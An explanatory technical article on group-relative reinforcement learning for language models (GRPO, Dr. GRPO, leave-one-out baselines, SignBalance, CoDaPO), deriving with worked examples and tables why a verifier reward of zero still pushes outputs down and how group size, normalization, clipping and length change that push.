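# Why a reward of zero is not neutral in group-relative reinforcement learning

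## What is group-relative training, and where does a reward of zero enter it?

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models. The trainer samples several outputs from the model for one prompt, scores each of them, then raises the probability of outputs that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Many training runs now take their scores from an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In a group-relative method, a score of 0 usually still changes the model, even though it looks like an absence of reward.

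### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose we are training a model on a maths problem with a known answer. The model, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The trainer draws eight outputs from the policy. These form the *group*, and each output has the other seven as its *siblings*. A *verifier* then gives each output a mark, called the *reward*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the usual kinds of verifier, which may compare final answers for maths, run tests for code, or apply a parser for structured tasks. In our example, two outputs are right and six are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

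Training uses these eight numbers to change the model's parameters, by means of the *log-probability gradient*. For a given output, this is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the logarithm of that output's probability fastest. A small step in this direction makes the output more likely, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less likely. Policy-gradient methods multiply each sampled output's gradient by a signed weight and add up the results.

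In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the weight can be the reward itself. Most methods first subtract a *baseline*, a reference value for what the policy earns on this prompt, and use the result, called the *advantage*, as the weight. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on REINFORCE-style training of language models, gives the usual reason: a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are. The log-probability gradient, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero.

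Before GRPO the common source of the baseline was a second network, the value model, which Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains alongside the policy and which is typically of comparable size. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model and used the average reward of the group instead. It then divided by the group's spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, m is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In the example, m = 2/8 = 0.25 and σ = 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update multiplies each output's gradient by its advantage and averages the results, which pushes the likelihood of the two correct outputs up and that of the other six down. Six outputs therefore get a negative weight even though the verifier never gives a negative reward. In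 *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count such updates as "negative learning", their term for lowering the likelihood of selected outputs. How strongly an output with a reward of 0 is pushed down depends on how many other outputs in its group scored 1. If none had, m would also be 0 and the rewards would have no effect on the update.

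Throughout, σ means the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by G, the number of outputs in the group, and takes the square root. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead. This shrinks every advantage, multiplying it by √((G − 1)/G). For a group of eight, that is 0.935, so an advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.54.

The verifier marks whole outputs, but the policy produces tokens. *DeepSeekMath* bridges the gap bluntly, by giving every token of output i the same advantage Aᵢ. If the output has Lᵢ tokens, its contribution to the update (before the average over the group) is

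(1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

A solution that sets up the right equation but makes a mistake in the last line therefore gets an advantage of −0.58 on its correct lines too. The paper also describes a finer variant, process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that end at or after it. A verifier that only checks final answers doesn't provide these step scores, so every token in the output gets the same advantage.

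The GRPO objective has two other parts, clipping and a KL penalty, and neither alters the advantage. Clipping, which comes from PPO, removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once the ratio of its new to its old probability has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours. At the first update on a fresh batch the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that many reasoning-oriented codebases turn this penalty off.

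### Leaving the sample out of its own baseline

The group mean has an awkward feature: it includes the reward of the very sample it serves to judge. The argument that a baseline adds no bias needs a baseline that does not depend on the output in question. The *leave-one-out* baseline meets that condition by averaging over the siblings only:

bᵢ = (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

*Back to Basics* credits this estimator to Kool and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, and applies it to language models under the name RLOO. In practice it differs from centring on the group mean by no more than a constant. The total reward of the group is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the mean is m = (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, and subtracting this from rᵢ gives

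rᵢ − m = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The factor is 7/8 for every sample in every group of eight, so a slightly different learning rate compensates for it.

When rᵢ = 0, the right-hand side becomes −((G − 1)/G) · bᵢ, which is the siblings' average reward multiplied by −7/8 when G = 8. In the example, the siblings of a wrong answer average 2/7, and 7/8 of that is the 0.25 from before. Under a 0/1 rule, the centred reward of a zero-reward sample therefore depends only on the rewards of the other seven outputs.

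*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed *Dr. GRPO* (for "GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the subtraction of the group mean but drops the division by σ and by output length. Its advantage is rᵢ − m, which is +0.75 or −0.25 in the example. By the identity above, this is 7/8 of the leave-one-out advantage. The objection to dividing by σ is that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, where σ is small because nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. The objection to dividing by length is that a long wrong output is then penalised less per token than a short one, which favours long wrong answers.

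The same paper reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, the outputs kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made the wrong answers substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by σ alone.

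Tests that isolate the effect of σ have given conflicting results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by σ generally hurt final performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports the opposite for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over three random seeds. With division by each group's σ, the model scored 87.1% on a hard split of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 84.2% for REINFORCE. On level 2 of the harder MATH set, it scored 58.3%, compared with 54.1% for REINFORCE. The tasks differ enough that both results may well hold.

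The dispute doesn't affect which way the update pushes a zero-reward sample. σ is positive in any group with at least two different rewards, so dividing by it can change only how hard the update pushes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes an option that takes the mean within each group and the standard deviation over the whole batch. This option doesn't change the direction either.

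### Moving the zero

Suppose someone rewrites the reward rule. They multiply every reward by a positive number a and add a number b, so that r becomes ar + b. The mean of the group becomes am + b. The distance of each reward from the mean becomes (ar + b) − (am + b) = a(r − m), and b has disappeared. All distances have grown by the factor a, so the standard deviation is now aσ. The new advantage is

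a(r − m) / (aσ) = (r − m) / σ

which is the old one. Bay and Yearick note the cancellation for an added constant, and the multiplier takes only the one extra step. With a = 2 and b = −1 the rule "1 if correct, 0 otherwise" turns into "+1 if correct, −1 otherwise", and the two train the model identically. The example group, under three versions of the rule:

| Reward if correct | Reward otherwise | Group mean | σ | Centred rewards (Dr. GRPO) | GRPO advantages |
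|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +0.75 and −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | +1.5 and −0.5 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 0 | −100 | −75 | 43.3 | +75 and −25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

In the last row, the two *correct* answers score 0 and the GRPO update is still the same, so a reward of zero carries no information on its own. Because each group has its own mean, b could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the update.

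In code, doubling all rewards changes the advantages slightly, because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), for instance, writes the denominator as σ + δ, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving δ. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, a reference page for its training code, gives 0.000001 as the default for such a constant. With that value, the advantages in the first two rows of the table differ by about one part in a million. The effect would be noticeable only under a rule whose rewards differ by amounts close to δ.

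In Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to every reward still has no effect. But because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, multiplying the rewards multiplies the advantages by the same factor, as the fifth column shows. For a plain gradient step, changing the rewards from 0/1 to −1/+1 is the same as doubling the learning rate. If the KL term is on, the change also halves that term's weight relative to the rewards.

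The proof holds only if a and b are the same for every output in the group. A rule with three levels, such as +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, is not a relabelling of a 0/1 rule, and under it a zero can be the highest reward in the group. If seven outputs are wrong and one declines to answer, the mean reward is −0.875 and the one that declines gets an advantage of +2.65.

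GRPO does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, which suited its first use. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a learned reward model, a network that outputs a score, and the trainer sampled 64 outputs per question. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparison within a group fits such models well, since developers typically train them on comparisons between outputs for the same question. *Back to Basics* gives the loss for this kind of training, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 0 from a model trained this way does not mark a natural boundary between good and bad. Verifiers, which came into wide use later, give a 0 that seems to have a definite meaning.

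### What a zero can stand for

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the output contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A reward of zero therefore covers two different kinds of output. A *failed attempt* tries the task and gets it wrong. An *off-task output* does not attempt the task; it may be an irrelevant reply, a string that the verifier cannot parse, or a refusal that nothing in the prompt warranted. In the example, five of the six zeros might be worked solutions that contain a mistake, and the sixth might be a paragraph about the weather. All six get −0.58, because the reward is the only property of an output that the formula uses.

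Telling the two apart requires a person or model to read the response. The same paper uses a GPT model as a judge for a different purpose, to check whether untrained base models answer questions at all. The judge is prompted to return 0 for irrelevant content or random talk and 1 for an attempt, "regardless of how complete or accurate the answer is". A wrong solution therefore gets 1 from the judge but 0 from the verifier. The judge's labels were used only for analysis, not in the reward.

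The border is not always clear. An output that hits the length limit halfway through a derivation is best treated as a failed attempt, since the model was clearly working on the problem. A sound solution is harder to classify when the parser cannot find its final answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* counted "unformatted" responses separately from correct and incorrect ones, and found more of them from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, than from the base model it was trained from.

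A designer could mark some of these cases with a separate reward for following the required format. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits format rewards, on the grounds that they can hinder exploration, and makes correctness the only outcome reward. A rule like this gives a failed attempt and an off-task output the same reward before the group's mean is computed, so no choice of baseline or divisor can distinguish them afterward.

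## How strongly is a zero-reward sample pushed down when other samples are rewarded?

A zero-reward sample is pushed down more strongly when more of the other samples in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.38 if one other answer is right and −2.65 if all seven others are, although its own reward is 0 in both cases. When rewards are 0 or 1, a short formula gives the penalty for any group.

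### The penalty on each sample

Suppose the verifier gives a 1 to k of the G outputs and a 0 to the rest, and that the group is *mixed*, meaning that it contains at least one of each. The mean reward is k/G. Each rewarded output lies 1 − k/G above the mean and each zero lies k/G below it, so the variance is

σ² = (1/G) · [k(1 − k/G)² + (G − k)(k/G)²] = k(G − k)/G²

and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Dividing the two distances by σ gives the two GRPO advantages:

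each zero: −√(k/(G − k))

each rewarded output: +√((G − k)/k)

The fraction k/(G − k) is the odds of success within the group, such as 7 to 1. The *effective penalty* on a zero, meaning the size of its negative advantage, is the square root of those odds. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same pair of formulas. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation and derives them as an approximation for large groups.

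For G = 8, the values are:

| Rewarded outputs (k) | Each zero, GRPO | Each rewarded output, GRPO | Each zero, Dr. GRPO | All zeros together, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.125 | −2.65 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.25 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.375 | −3.87 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 5 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −0.625 | −3.87 |
| 6 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.75 | −3.46 |
| 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

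The steep rise in the second column comes from subtracting the group mean, not from dividing by σ. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, and its penalty also grows sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, from 0.125 to 0.875. Dividing by σ doubles the penalty for an even split and roughly triples it at k = 1 and k = 7, which makes the penalties at both ends about one and a half times as large relative to the middle.

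Dividing by the standard deviation matters more in larger groups. If only one sample in a group of G fails, its advantage under GRPO is −√(G − 1), which is −3.87 for a group of 16 and −7.94 for a group of 64. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the advantage is −(G − 1)/G, which never reaches −1.

Small groups also can't produce very small nonzero penalties. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, an exact baseline of 0.05 would give every failure a centred reward of −0.05. In a group of eight, a failure instead gets 0 if all the other outputs failed, and −0.125 or lower if any succeeded. Over many groups, the average is 7/8 of the exact value. But if the trainer replaces groups in which all outputs scored the same with new samples, only the larger penalties remain, and they average −0.145. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this effect of keeping only mixed groups.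 For correct responses, it finds that dividing by σ rescales the bias without removing it.

### The penalty on all the zeros together

The group contains G − k zeros, so their advantages add up to

−(G − k) · √(k/(G − k)) = −√(k(G − k))

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives this total and shows that the rewarded outputs receive the same total with a positive sign. As the last column of the table shows, the total peaks at an even split and is the same for seven failures and one success as for one failure and seven successes.

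The effect on the model depends on how alike the seven failures are. If they are seven different wrong solutions, the update pushes each of them down lightly. If they are seven copies of the same string, their gradients are identical and add up, so the push on that string is 7 × 0.38 ≈ 2.65, as strong as the push on a lone failure. When the model produces an output often, the total push on that output is therefore larger than the penalty per sample.

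### The update as a contrast between two averages

Write S₁ for the average log-probability gradient of the rewarded outputs and S₀ for that of the zeros. GRPO multiplies each output's gradient by its advantage and averages over the group. The k rewarded gradients add up to kS₁ and the others to (G − k)S₀, so the update is

(1/G) · [√((G − k)/k) · kS₁ − √(k/(G − k)) · (G − k)S₀]

Both coefficients inside the brackets simplify to √(k(G − k)), which leaves

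(√(k(G − k))/G) · (S₁ − S₀) = σ(S₁ − S₀)

Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. It holds for any group size and any model if rewards are binary and we ignore clipping and the KL penalty. The same steps without dividing by the standard deviation give σ²(S₁ − S₀) for Dr. GRPO. For a given mixed group, GRPO and Dr. GRPO therefore move the model in the same direction but by different amounts.

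Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is strictly σ times the length of S₁ − S₀. The length of S₁ − S₀ is 1 in the one-parameter model they use for much of their analysis, but it varies in a language model. If the right and wrong answers to a prompt have similar gradients, the update is small even when the group is evenly split.

GRPO favours nearly decided prompts only in comparison with Dr. GRPO. By the identity, at equal S₁ − S₀, an even split produces a larger update than a 7–1 split under GRPO, by a factor of 1.5, because σ is 0.5 for the even split and 0.33 for the 7–1 split. Under Dr. GRPO the factor is 2.3. Dividing by σ is nevertheless often described as favouring nearly decided prompts over contested ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns of this because a 7–1 group has a tiny standard deviation.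 The odd one out in such a group does get the largest advantage in the table, but the group's total update is still smaller than that of an even split.

### Which prompts gain weight

This difference affects what the training optimizes. Let p be the model's probability of solving a prompt. Up to a constant factor, Dr. GRPO's average update follows the gradient of p itself, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every prompt. In large groups, GRPO's average update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), measures how much a small gain in p counts. It is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

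Bay and Yearick calculated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. Problems with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total size of the updates without the division and 24.7% with it. The share for problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

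The calculation assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, the outputs for an extreme prompt often all score the same and contribute nothing. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, the average GRPO update is only 54% of its large-group value. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. The extreme prompts' share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it, a much smaller shift than in the large-group calculation and closer to what a typical run would produce.

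After 150 steps of the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from Dr. GRPO taking smaller steps at the same learning rate, since σ² is at most half of σ. The simulation gives each prompt its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt can't help or harm another, though it can in a language model.

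Multiplying all the rewards on a prompt by the same factor can't correct this weighting under GRPO, because the factor cancels. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also points this out.

### How clipping and output length change the push

Clipping starts to matter when the trainer makes more than one update on the same batch. If the clipping band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, the updates push down the probability of a token in a zero-reward sample until it falls below 0.8 times its value at sampling. Then the gradient from that token's reward term becomes zero.

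Clipping limits how far training on one batch pushes a token's probability down, but it doesn't cap the advantage. A sample with an advantage of −2.65 is initially pushed down about seven times as hard as one at −0.38, though clipping stops both at the same probability ratio. One large step can overshoot that limit. In the next batch, the trainer measures ratios from the new policy, so the push can resume. Ten batches that each cut a token's probability to 0.8 of its previous value would leave it at about 11% of where it began.

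There is no limit on the weight of a negative sample when a token's probability rises. The update multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio, so if other updates have raised a token's probability to 1.5 times its old value, a zero-reward sample that contains the token pushes it down with 1.5 times the usual weight.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping favours increases in probability over decreases, and that this helps explain why models grow more confident during GRPO training, even in their wrong answers. Clipping stops the push in both directions, so the cutoff alone is weak support for this argument. Multiplication by the probability ratio may better explain the imbalance, because it strengthens an upward push as the token's probability rises and weakens a downward push as it falls.

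Output length affects how strongly a sample is pushed down from the first update, because standard GRPO divides each sample's summed token loss by its length. At an advantage of −1, each token in a failed 100-token sample gets a weight of −0.01, while each token in a failed 2,000-token sample gets −0.0005, a twentieth as much.

Zhou and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token of every zero-reward output the same weight. A longer failure therefore has more total weight. The positive and negative weights also no longer balance when rewarded and unrewarded outputs differ in average length. If the failures are on average twice as long as the successes, the total negative weight is twice the total positive weight.

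### Does a larger advantage mean better learning?

A larger advantage makes a sample count for more in the update, which is useful only if the sample carries information about how to improve. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested what happens when only the advantage grows. The researchers selected 4,300 MATH problems for which all eight of the starting model's outputs were correct. Such groups give GRPO nothing to compare, so they added artificial zeros to the rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. These zeros did not correspond to any generated text, so the update had no failure to push down. Their only effect was to give all eight correct outputs the same positive advantage.

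The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over eight benchmarks. The advantages follow from the researchers' formula, which uses the sample standard deviation.

| Artificial zeros added | Advantage of each correct output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | +0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | +0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | +0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | +0.97 | 32.36 |

Every version with artificial zeros did worse than standard GRPO, and those with two or eight zeros fell well below the untrained model's 35.76. A likely reason is that the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. If the model almost always solves a prompt, raising the probability of all eight correct outputs has little effect on average, but in any one group it favours whatever the model happened to sample, and a larger advantage amplifies this noise.

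The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better with artificial zeros. Its average rose from 28.93 to 29.15 with two zeros and to 30.70 with three. Three runs of standard GRPO on this model ranged from 28.93 to 29.74, so the result for two zeros is within normal variation. The result for three is above that range but comes from a single run.

Yang and colleagues also tried zero-reward samples that contained actual text. They asked the model to solve the problem as a student with a plausible misconception would, and put two of these wrong solutions into each group of eight. This raised the average to 41.22 for the 4B model and 31.53 for the 1.7B model. When they instead used correct solutions with only the final answer changed to a wrong one, the averages fell to 33.38 and 27.70, both below standard GRPO.

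If both versions used two wrong outputs out of eight, as the main set-up did, they had the same rewards and advantages. Their scores on the 4B model still differ by almost eight points. In the version with replaced answers, GRPO applied the negative advantage to a whole chain of correct reasoning, which probably explains the damage. The effect of a penalty therefore depends heavily on the text it is applied to.

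The same concern applies to rewarded outputs, because a model can reach a correct answer by guessing. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO's square-root formulas give lucky guesses too much weight. Take a question with four options and a group of 16 outputs. Blind guessing would produce four correct outputs on average, so a single correct output is no evidence of reasoning. Yet GRPO gives that output an advantage of √15 = 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct output in an evenly split group. Suppose the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. It is then right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the time, and fewer than a third of its correct outputs come from reasoning.

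The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues classified 56% of the problems in the MATH training set as having answers from a small set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. Always answering "2" would solve 2.69% of the training set.

SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every correct output an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −k/(G − k), so the advantages still sum to zero. Only the magnitude for correct outputs is independent of the group's composition, although the paper presents both magnitudes that way. The penalty on a wrong output equals the odds of success, whereas GRPO uses their square root, so it depends even more on the other outputs in the group. A single wrong output in a group of eight gets −7, compared with −2.65 under GRPO.

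In a mixed group, these advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(k/(G − k)). By the same algebra as before, the update is (k/G)(S₁ − S₀). SignBalance therefore moves weight from prompts the model rarely solves to prompts it usually solves. On hard questions, this reduces the weight of lucky guesses and rare good reasoning equally.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of 16. SignBalance averaged 36.61 over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.24 for GRPO. The largest gains were on tests with a small set of possible answers, as expected from the argument about guessing. The score on SAT-Math rose from 65.62 with GRPO to 71.88 with SignBalance, and on AQuA, also multiple-choice, from 29.53 to 35.43. It fell from 56.60 to 53.60 on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers. A simpler version that gave every correct output +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other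 outputs in the group, averaged 35.09.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between SignBalance and GRPO shrank to about one point (43.78 compared with 42.80). With a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine, SignBalance averaged 37.80 on six benchmarks, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1, an existing method.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. Every SAT-Math score in the 0.5B comparison is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the gap was only four questions. The researchers also chose each 0.5B run's best checkpoint using the same benchmark average that they report, although their curves show SignBalance ahead for most of the training. And as written, SignBalance's pseudocode gives +1 to every output of an all-correct group, where GRPO gives 0, so the two methods differ in more than how they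 weight mixed groups.

As a model improves during a GRPO run, k rises in most groups. The formulas then predict small positive advantages for the many successes and large negative ones for the few remaining failures. Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and compared checkpoints on 100 fixed questions per difficulty level, with 20 outputs per question. By step 240, most outputs had advantages near zero, while the failures had become rarer and their advantages more negative.

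They write that the penalty tends to minus infinity as the success rate approaches one. In a real group, it can't go below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for the groups of eight they trained with. The gradients they measured also shrank during training. On the hardest problems, their average size fell from 5.60 to 2.19, so a larger penalty on a rare failure doesn't necessarily change the model more.

CoDaPO reduces the weight of prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. It multiplies the GRPO advantage by a measure of the model's confidence and by 1 − 4(d − ½)², where d is the share of failures in the group. The second factor equals 4σ², so in a group of eight it is 1 for an even split and 0.44 at k = 1 and k = 7. The table compares the resulting penalties on a zero-reward sample in a group of eight, leaving out CoDaPO's confidence factor and its different treatment of length.

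| Method | Update as a multiple of S₁ − S₀ | Each zero at k = 1 | Each zero at k = 4 | Each zero at k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | σ | −0.38 | −1 | −2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | σ² | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| SignBalance | k/G | −0.14 | −1 | −7 |
| CoDaPO | 4σ³ | −0.17 | −1 | −1.16 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CoDaPO averaged 41.30 over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 39.08 for GRPO and 38.64 for Dr. GRPO. Much of this gain comes from parts of the method other than the difficulty factor, including resampling the most useful prompts. In a separate test on three of the benchmarks, the difficulty factor alone raised the average from 30.44 to 31.32.

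SignBalance penalizes the lone failure much more than GRPO does, and CoDaPO penalizes it less, yet both outscored GRPO. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and benchmarks differ, but they don't support the idea that a larger penalty on a zero-reward sample is better in general.

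## Would zero be neutral if no baseline were subtracted?

Without a baseline, a reward of 0 would be neutral only for the individual sample. An output with a reward of 0 has a weight of 0 in the update and so contributes nothing, as *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) notes for REINFORCE. But the update still makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Since all the probabilities sum to one, the outputs that score 0 must lose the probability that the rewarded ones gain. On average, they lose exactly as much as they would with a baseline.

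### What one step does to the logits

Consider a policy that picks one outcome from a fixed list. Each outcome j has a *logit* zⱼ, an unnormalized score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Let the logits themselves be the parameters. Suppose the trainer draws outcome i and multiplies its log-probability gradient by a weight w. A step of size η then changes the logits as follows:

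the drawn outcome i: +ηw(1 − pᵢ)

every other outcome j: −ηw pⱼ

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives both lines and notes that the changes add up to zero. A positive weight raises the drawn outcome's logit and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. A negative weight does the reverse, and a weight of 0 changes nothing. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the same rule for a single token of a language model, where the possible outcomes are the tokens in the vocabulary.

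Now average over many draws. Outcome j comes up with probability pⱼ and has weight wⱼ, which adds ηpⱼwⱼ to its logit on average. Every draw, including a draw of j itself, also subtracts ηpⱼ times its own weight. That averages to ηpⱼw̄, where w̄ is the average weight, so the total is ηpⱼ(wⱼ − w̄). With a baseline b, the weight is rⱼ − b and the average weight is r̄ − b, where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The b cancels:

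average change of zⱼ = η · pⱼ · (rⱼ − r̄)

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves the same result, as step size times probability times advantage.

The average reward appears in this formula even if the trainer doesn't subtract it, because raising one outcome's probability in a softmax lowers the rest. For a zero-reward outcome, the average change is −ηpⱼr̄, which is negative as soon as the policy earns any reward. A baseline of −1 would give every zero-reward sample a weight of +1, but the average change would be the same.

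### Correct, failed and off-task

Take a prompt with three possible outcomes. The policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.2, a failed attempt with probability 0.7 and an off-task output with probability 0.1. Only the correct answer earns a reward, so r̄ = 0.2. In units of η, the average logit changes are:

- correct: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.16
- failed: 0.7 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.14
- off-task: 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02

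A baseline does change which samples produce these totals. The table breaks down each total by the samples that produce it, first without a baseline and then with a baseline of 0.2.

| Source of the change | Correct logit | Failed logit | Off-task logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No baseline:** correct samples | +0.160 | −0.140 | −0.020 |
| Failed and off-task samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Baseline of 0.2:** correct samples | +0.128 | −0.112 | −0.016 |
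| Failed samples | +0.028 | −0.042 | +0.014 |
| Off-task samples | +0.004 | +0.014 | −0.018 |
| Total in either case | +0.160 | −0.140 | −0.020 |

Without a baseline, the off-task logit falls only because correct samples displace the other outcomes. With the baseline, zero-reward samples also lower the logits of their own outcomes. The off-task logit then changes by −0.020. Off-task samples contribute −0.018 of this, but failed samples contribute +0.014, because pushing down the failed outcome raises the off-task logit. Together, the two kinds of zero-reward samples contribute −0.004, a fifth of the decline.

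That fifth equals the baseline. When rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting a baseline b shifts a fraction b of the decline from the rewarded samples to the zero-reward ones. If the model solved the prompt 90% of the time and the baseline were also 0.9, zero-reward samples would account for 90% of the decline.

Group normalization changes the size of this average update but not its direction. As derived above, the update from a mixed group is the difference between the average gradients of its rewarded and unrewarded outputs, multiplied by σ in GRPO or σ² in Dr. GRPO, and the expected difference is the same for every mixed group. For groups of eight on this prompt, Dr. GRPO multiplies all three average changes by 7/8, and GRPO multiplies them by about 2.1. The decline of zero-reward outcomes is therefore a property of any policy gradient on a softmax, and the group baseline adds an explicit negative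 weight on each zero-reward sample in a mixed group.

### A lower logit and a higher probability

A logit has meaning only relative to the other logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. To first order, the change in an outcome's log-probability is its logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by probability:

change of log pⱼ ≈ Δzⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ

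*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) calls the right-hand side the *centred logit change*. In the example, the average is 0.2 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.1 × 0.02 = −0.068. Subtracting it gives:

| | Correct | Failed | Off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.228 | −0.072 | +0.048 |

The off-task output becomes more likely even though its reward is zero and its logit falls. The logit of the common failure falls much further, which raises the probability of both other outcomes. With a step size of 0.1, the new probabilities are 20.5% for correct, 69.5% for failed and 10.05% for off-task.

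This can happen even when the off-task output is in the group and gets a negative advantage. Suppose a group of eight has two correct outputs, five failures and one off-task output. Under Dr. GRPO, each of the six zeros has an advantage of −0.25, and the logits change by +0.188 for correct outputs, −0.156 for failures and −0.031 for the off-task output. The probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.075, so the off-task output's log-probability still rises by 0.044. If the sixth zero had been another failure, the off-task output's logit would not have changed and its log-probability would have risen by 0.094, about twice as much.

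How far this result carries over to a language model depends on how concentrated the model's failures are. The example treats "failed" as a single outcome with probability 0.7, but a model may have many different wrong solutions to the same problem. If the 0.7 is split into 70 separate failures with probability 0.01 each, the result reverses. The off-task output, now the most common zero, loses 0.049 in log-probability, while each failure loses 0.031. Rare zeros gain only when one failure dominates, which is plausible for a choice between a few likely tokens and less plausible for whole solutions of a thousand tokens.

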